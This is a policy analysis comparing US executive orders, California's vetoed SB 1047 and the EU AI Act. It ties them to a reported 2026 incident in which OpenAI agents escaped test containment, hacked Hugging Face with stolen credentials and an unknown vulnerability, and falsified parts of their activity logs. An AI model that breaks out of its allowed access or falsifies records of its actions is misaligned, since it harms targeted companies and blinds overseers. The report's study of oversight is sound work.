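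Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the first model that Epoch estimates was clearly above the order's reporting threshold, at about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. xAI released it in February 2025, less than six weeks after the order was revoked. By these estimates, no model known to exceed the threshold was released to the public while the order was in force.

But the duty also covered training that was under way or planned. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 53 days to train a model like Grok 3 at its theoretical maximum speed, and more than five months at a third of that speed. Unless xAI had a far larger cluster, it must have started the run while the order was still in force, and planned it even earlier. If Epoch's estimate is right, xAI very probably had something to report. Whether it reported anything is not public.

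A lawyer for xAI might have argued that the order, read literally, did not apply until a model was finished, because its interim trigger refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The duties themselves, however, extend to planned models. The proposed rule would have resolved the ambiguity by covering any run above the threshold that a company planned to conduct within six months.

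The order's reporting duties took effect early relative to finished models and roughly on time relative to training. They ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, four months before the first precautionary biology rating.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which contains the reasons for the revocation and instructions for dealing with what remained of the earlier order. Its text, in the Federal Register (2025), presents the earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". It attributes the United States' lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and presents systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" as necessary to keep that lead. The order makes it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI to promote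 human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, put the objection more sharply that June. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

The case for revoking Order 14110 as a whole is stronger than the case for ending its reporting duties. The order also set policy on workers, civil rights and equity, and the complaint about social agendas fits those parts better than it fits reports on training runs. Trump could have kept the reporting section and revoked the rest. Order 14179 gives no example of a project that the reports had delayed. The Commerce Department had estimated that the paperwork under its proposed rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours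 a year, or about 333 hours each for fifteen companies. That is about two months of one employee's time, a small burden for companies that could afford the largest training runs in the world.

However, the estimate was the department's own and left out costs that are harder to count, such as the risk of trade secrets leaking from a government office. The order also let the commerce secretary change the technical thresholds, so companies could not be sure the duties would stay narrow. Lutnick's point about national security also has some merit. The order was partly meant to address the risk of amateurs making bioweapons, but because of the law it relied on, the department had to defend its rule largely in terms of military supply, with examples such as missile launchers and signals intelligence.

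The revocation ended both the instruction to require reports and the deadlines for rules on cloud providers, but it did not automatically undo everything agencies had already done. Order 14179 required officials to review all actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant any exemptions the law allowed.

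A finished regulation would have been harder to undo than the reporting duties were, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal of a final rule and take comments on it, which can last many months. The survey came 88 days after Biden signed the order, and Trump revoked the order in a day, both without a vote in Congress.

The power to require these reports remains, because the department had acted under the Defense Production Act through a much older delegation, Executive Order 13603, which did not depend on Order 14110. A future president could order another survey and have it issued within weeks, and a successor could cancel it just as quickly.

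The US AI Safety Institute also survived. The Biden administration had set it up inside NIST in November 2023 to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Much of the technical work therefore continued, but for a different purpose. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects Congress to ask how the two renamings and recent staff changes have affected its capacity and independence.

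### Federal policy since the revocation

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI rules. A president cannot override state laws by executive order, and Congress had declined to override them. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) recounts that supporters failed in 2025 to attach such a measure to the budget law and then to the defence policy law. The Justice Department set up a litigation task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that other parts of the order had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of "burdensome" laws.

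Claude Mythos Preview then changed the discussion in Washington. Anthropic restricted the release of the model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. By early May, officials were considering whether to require government clearance before the release of some frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs.

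On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump signed the much milder Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the White House had dropped a planned signing in May because Trump feared the order would weaken America's lead over China.

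Order 14110 required developers to report information about their models, while Trump's 2026 order goes further by seeking access to the models themselves, but only voluntarily. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes how the 2026 order uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability, rather than training compute, to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Measuring the ability directly avoids the weaknesses of training compute as a proxy, but developers cannot look up a classified threshold in advance. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, understood the order to apply only to models that are a real step up in cyber capability.

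A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute argues for light regulation and cites how the White House has used its evaluation framework as an example of wide discretion leading to arbitrary and unfair decisions. Cato wants any emergency power over models to have a clear threshold and be subject to judicial review.

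On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the findings. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies reported to the Commerce Department under Order 14110, but under the accord the reports go to each company's own board.

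Reporting to the government may return. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work includes a review of how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

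Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, effective in January. The leading AI bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which Order 14110 did not do.

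Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting the bill since the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

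Other proposals go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan is more relevant to what happened in January 2025, because it would have prevented a president from abolishing CAISI by order. It would have written the centre into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

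None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Any that the outgoing Congress leaves unpassed will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most will then need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has opposed binding safety rules and can veto bills until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours. The companies can decline for now, but the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

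## SB 1047: the bill vetoed in 2024 and what it would have covered

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, California came close to adopting a much stricter law. SB 1047, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers to plan against disaster before training a model and let the state sue those that broke the rules. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows at least six amendments between May and August 2024. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

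### Covered models and critical harm

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

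A model could meet the compute condition but not the cost condition. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run just above 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the bill would have covered the model. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $69 million and the bill would not have applied. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have been adjusted for inflation.

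The bill's target was "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence
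- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill would have covered a harm only if the model caused or materially enabled it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for a chatbot that repeated a public textbook.

### The duties and their starting dates

Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* divides SB 1047's duties into those that would have applied before training, before use or release, and while the model was in use.

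Before training a covered model, SB 1047 would have required the developer to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and follow the protocol as written. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so a developer that released its model's parameters publicly would not have needed a way to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

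Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. After release, the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, hire an outside auditor every year and submit an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.

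Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules, although employees could have gone to court over retaliation for whistleblowing. If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. A developer that filed a report late, without causing harm or an imminent threat, would have risked a court order but not this penalty.

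SB 1047 sets no starting date for most of its duties. Under California's default rule, an ordinary statute signed in September takes effect on the following 1 January.

| Provision | Would have begun |
|---|---|
| Security, shutdown ability and safety protocol before training | 1 January 2025 |
| Risk assessment and safeguards before release | 1 January 2025 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2025 |
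| Identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | 1 January 2025 |
| Whistleblower protections | 1 January 2025 |
| Annual outside audits | 1 January 2026 |
| Penalties based on the cost of training compute | Violations from 1 January 2026 |
| Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | 1 January 2026 |
| State rules on compute thresholds and audits | By 1 January 2027 |

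The start date for audits changed during the summer. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists proposed amendments that would have started audits in 2028, but the final text would have started them in 2026. Auditors would have had to follow the state's audit regulations, but the state had until January 2027 to write them, so auditors in 2026 would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

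### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted the bill's aim but rejected its method. His most specific objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous. He also wrote that such a law might hold back useful innovation.

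Newsom's point that small models can also be dangerous is sound, and the bill's cost condition strengthens it. However far the state agency lowered the compute threshold, the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But that is a reason to add rules for small models, not to leave large ones without any. Newsom's case for a veto also depended on his claims that a partial rule would mislead the public or suppress innovation, and he gave no evidence for either in his veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold.

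Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, setting strict standards for a large system's most basic functions whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating by use is reasonable for hospital or bank software, but it works less well for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot know during training where customers will put them. A rule based on where a model is deployed would also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

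Newsom also argued that California should not settle for a law uninformed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. He pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. Yet he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

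Newsom could consistently ask for evidence and refuse to wait for a catastrophe if the evidence could come from tests. He wanted measurement before regulation, and did not require harm. After the veto he convened a group of experts, who published their final report on 17 June 2025. According to a passage reproduced in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, evidence had grown, even since the group's March draft, that models add to weapons risks from novices and to concerns about loss of control. The kind of evidence Newsom wanted therefore arrived without a catastrophe, less than nine months after the veto.

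Newsom weakened his position by never saying how much evidence would be enough. A governor could apply the same standard every year and always find the evidence insufficient. Newsom also relied on a federal institute whose mission the Trump administration soon changed.

### Opponents and supporters in 2024

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047, an unusual step for a state bill. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction". These descriptions were hard to refute in September 2024, because no developer had yet placed a model under its own stronger biological safeguards and probably no model on the market exceeded the bill's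 compute threshold.

Supporters could answer that the bill was aimed at models that did not exist yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described its targets as upcoming systems just beyond the flagship models of the day, such as GPT-4. If the dangers stayed hypothetical, a developer would have had to write a protocol, run some tests and pay an auditor, which a company spending more than $100 million on a single training run could probably afford. The liability provisions were a more serious worry, because nobody knew how a court would decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Judges would have had to consider, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and few such protocols existed in 2024.

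Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made a different objection in a letter to Wiener that August. He wanted frontier AI policy to come from the federal government and warned that state laws would slow innovation. One national rule would be simpler to follow than fifty state rules, but Congress had not passed one, and Wiener based his reply to the veto on that. *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* quotes his complaint that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

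Wiener overstated this slightly, since the reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 were binding for another sixteen weeks, but he was right that no federal law required developers to test their models or make them safe. Teri Olle, in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the veto gave up the country's most promising chance to put guardrails on AI development. The federal alternative that opponents preferred was still not in place by December 2026.

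### Whether OpenAI would have owed a report

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of the bill. The duty to report covered any "artificial intelligence safety incident", an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a covered model acts on its own, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, or the parameters escape
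- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses the model without authority to cause critical harm or materially enable it

OpenAI's agents acted in a way nobody had requested and got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack therefore matches at least two items on the list.

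The models would very probably have been covered too. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that two took part, one of them unreleased. Their training compute is not public, but it would be surprising if OpenAI's leading models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations or less than $100 million to train. The bill also covered copies of a model combined with other software, so connecting the models to software tools would not have exempted them.

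A dispute would have centred on whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. The damage was small by the bill's standards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Hugging Face also probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's lawyers could also have argued that the incident exposed an existing risk without increasing it.

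The better reading is that OpenAI would have owed a report, because the definition of a reportable incident is based on risk, so the harm itself could be slight. Hundreds of agents outside their developer's control attacked a real company for about two and a half days. The bill's definition of critical harm includes a model that commits crimes with limited human oversight and causes $500 million of damage. The agents had committed crimes with limited oversight, and until somebody stopped them, they could have caused more damage than they did.

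The state might not have learned much from a report on the July attack alone, because the attorney general could have read about the attack in the news before the report was due. The bill gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, which suggests a deadline of 23 July, and it announced the attack on 21 July.

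Earlier reports could have mattered more. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of these may have been too minor to report, and the company may have understood some only in hindsight. But if OpenAI had reported even one serious case to the attorney general in May or June, the state could have started asking questions before the July attack.

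### Testing, shutdown and audits

The bill only partly exempted testing inside a company. The duty to assess a model before use, and the ban on using one that posed an unreasonable risk, did not apply to activity exclusively related to training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's hacking tests would normally fall within that exception, though the state could have argued that an evaluation with such weak containment was not reasonable. The requirements for incident reports, cybersecurity protections and a safety protocol had no such exception. The protocol had to manage the risks of developing models as well as operating them.

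The shutdown duty would probably have made little difference in July. It required the ability to stop a model, and OpenAI could presumably stop agents running on its own computers. It did not stop them during the attack because it did not yet know what they were doing, and some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

The bill's requirement that developers write down the conditions for a shutdown is more relevant. If OpenAI's protocol had listed unauthorised internet access as a condition, the company might have stopped the tests at the first sign of it. But developers would have written their own conditions, and the bill would not have let state officials order a shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts convened by Newsom now recommends giving officials that power.

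The bill's requirement for outside audits would have had the best chance of changing events. Developers would have needed an auditor from January 2026, six months before the attack. The bill would have required the auditor to assess the company's internal controls and given it access to unredacted documents. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the attack, worked under much tighter limits. OpenAI restricted them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. An annual audit might still have missed the problem, either because it took place before OpenAI built the test environment that failed or because it reviewed the rules for testing without finding the software flaw that the agents exploited.

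The bill would also have given the state a more direct claim in court. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and orders that the company change its practices. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for one violation that harmed property would have been a tenth of the cost of the model's training compute, which would have been at least $10 million. Bonta would still have had to prove that OpenAI broke a duty in the bill, because an escape alone does not show a lack of reasonable care.

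OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case is some evidence that California still had a legal response to the attack after the veto.

### Wiener's claim in September 2026

In September 2026 Wiener told Mission Local that the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047", and noted that an event could trigger the bill in several ways. The bill's text largely supports him on reporting. Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, also said that the critics of 2024 had been wrong. They were wrong to treat loss of control as science fiction, but the attack did not involve the mass casualties or enormous damage that the bill was written to prevent.

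Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose predecessor, Encode Justice, co-sponsored the bill. He claimed more cautiously that California "could have started" to set up mandatory audits and measures against such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. For safety protocols, it would have been closer to one year, because SB 53's equivalent duties began in January 2026. For audits, two years is right if the comparison is with Illinois, where they become mandatory in 2028. California still does not require them.

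Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said the criticism ignored SB 53, which the state had designed to be updated as threats changed. But state officials had already concluded that the attack did not meet that law's reporting threshold. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, said they had no regrets, and Khanna repeated that regulation belongs at the federal level. None of them disputed Wiener's claim about what SB 1047 would have covered.

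Nine days after the article appeared, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators and a kill switch, both of which were in the vetoed bill, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that by late November he wanted legislators to pass new AI rules within 30 days. His later support for much of the bill's content does not show whether he should have signed it given the evidence available in 2024.

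### Why the law might not have survived intact

This assumes that SB 1047 would have been in force, unchanged, in July 2026. A developer could have challenged it in court, and a judge might have suspended some duties during the case. The bill was severable, so if a court had struck down one part, the rest would have stayed in force, but the part struck down could have been the audit or incident-reporting requirements.

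The bill also said that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed in 2025, when California had no AI law stricter than SB 53. SB 1047, with its audits and large penalties, would have given supporters of those attempts a stronger example of the laws they wanted to block, and perhaps a few more votes. It would also have been an obvious first target for the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws from January 2026.

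California's legislators could have weakened or delayed the law themselves. They had already changed the audit date once, and New York later postponed its own act after the governor signed it.

Developers would have behaved differently too, though it is hard to guess how. Facing an auditor and large penalties, OpenAI might have built a better test environment. It might instead have interpreted "safety incident" narrowly, or looked less hard for events it would have to report. The July attack depended on particular models finding a particular software flaw, so a law that changed OpenAI's testing schedule by a few weeks could have prevented the attack by accident or led to a different escape.

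## The EU AI Act: obligations in 2025, enforcement in 2026

The EU AI Act takes effect in four stages, the last of which is still to come, and sources give different start dates depending on which part of the law they mean. The European Commission gives 1 August 2024 as its entry into force. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025) uses the same term for 2 August 2025, when duties began for the developers of general-purpose models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* says the Act "kicks in on August 2", meaning 2 August 2026.

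| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act becomes part of EU law, with no duties yet for their developers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for models that reach the EU market on or after this day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

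EUbusiness confirms that models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so two models of almost the same age can have different deadlines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, ten weeks before the duties began, and has until 2027 to make it comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, so they applied to it at launch. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its site WSGR Data Advisor, advises companies to work out which deadline applies to each of their models and to write down why. The extra two years may not matter much for the leading developers, because they replace their models so often that few of the older ones will still be on sale in 2027.

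### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which are hard to regulate by use because their developers cannot know how customers will use them.

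OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, were still settling their positions. The Council agreed its version a week later. It mentioned general-purpose systems but left most of the detail for the Commission to fill in later. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models". That autumn France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly out of concern for young European AI companies. The compromise of December 2023 kept the duties binding but split them into two tiers, a light one for all general-purpose models and a heavier one for those with "systemic risk". The Act was signed on 13 June 2024.

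The 2021 proposal is therefore a poor starting point for measuring how early Europe acted on frontier models. The EU was early to regulate AI, but its rules for frontier models date from 2023.

### What providers must do

The Act places its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines date from 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

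Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out both tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation
- tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

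- evaluate the model, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

Releasing a model under an open licence can remove some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The copyright and training-summary duties apply regardless of licence or systemic risk.

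The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on six trillion tokens slightly exceeds this threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

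This second route addresses part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a law based on size misses small but dangerous models. The EU can apply these rules to a small general-purpose model without changing the law, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

The lower threshold also meant that the European rules had models to apply to from the start. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 already exceeded the European threshold when OpenAI released it in March 2023, before EU lawmakers had agreed on a threshold.

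### The code of practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail on how to do so to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The Commission approved it only on 1 August, as Baker McKenzie noted. Drafts had been public since the previous November, which lessened the harm from the delay, but companies could not be sure what the final version would require until it was published.

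The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it names four dangers that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including help that makes them easier to cause
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
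- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups, or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Only the first three dangers match the targets of the American laws. The European definition of loss of control doesn't require deception, so the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests fit it more easily than the example in Executive Order 14110. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* adds threats to fundamental rights, which providers have to consider when they look for risks beyond the four.

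For each danger, a provider that follows the code describes how its model might cause the harm, tests for the abilities involved, and compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards or hold the model back. By the time the model goes on the market, the provider also sends a report explaining its decision to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. As with the companies' own rulebooks, the provider still sets the risk levels, but under the code a public authority sees its reasoning.

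Signing the code is voluntary. It gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that decline must find another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Meta refused in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act's duties still apply to both xAI and Meta.

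### The year without powers

For the first twelve months, the AI Office could receive notifications and question companies in its technical compliance dialogues, but it could not compel them to answer, insist on testing a model or order a company to withdraw a model.

Participants describe the year as friendly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler called the AI Office's approach "very cooperative". Both had reasons to be positive, since the Commission was describing its own work and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

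Persuasion worked less well on training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training content, or none. Some had not replied to the Commission's informal questions about copyright. The summaries are supposed to be public, so outsiders can see when one is missing. But they can't similarly check whether companies took the safety duties more seriously, because safety reports go to the AI Office.

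The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also began in that year. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", which it could not do until its enforcement powers started two days later.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office still treats dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and intends to use these powers when dialogue is not enough.

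### What the Omnibus postponed

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force six days before the enforcement powers began. It delayed some of the Act's best-known rules, but not those for frontier models.

The delay concerns the rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these rules were due in August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

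The Omnibus did not change any of the dates for general-purpose models. Lawfare had predicted in May that the proposal would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these models, and Wilson Sonsini confirmed after adoption that the start date for enforcement had not changed. The sixteen-month extension therefore applies to a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, but not to the company that trained the underlying model.

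The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes powers to inspect premises and interview people over these systems. Those powers apply to finished systems, so they may not help an official who wants to see how a company tests an unreleased model.

### The requests of August 2026

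The AI Office used its new powers within a month, starting with requests for information. Accounts of these requests differ on the date, the number of recipients and the extent to which a company had to answer.

Mätzler dates the first letters to Monday, 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first letters, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers "this week", and on the same day *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described the requests as sent. Mätzler's clients were also likely to be among the recipients, which supports the earlier date.

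The Commission asked two sets of questions. One was about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. The other set was about copyright and the missing summaries of training data.

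Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions and an unspecified number of others received the safety questions. Borak gives a total of more than 30 companies across the United States, Europe and Asia. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that on 9 October Virkkunen spoke of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright. Her figures add up to roughly Borak's total, so Euractiv and Mondaq probably mistook the combined total for the number that received the copyright questions.

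Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent guidance on how to do an outside evaluation along with its requests. Companies that had no such evaluation to describe therefore learned what the AI Office expected of future ones.

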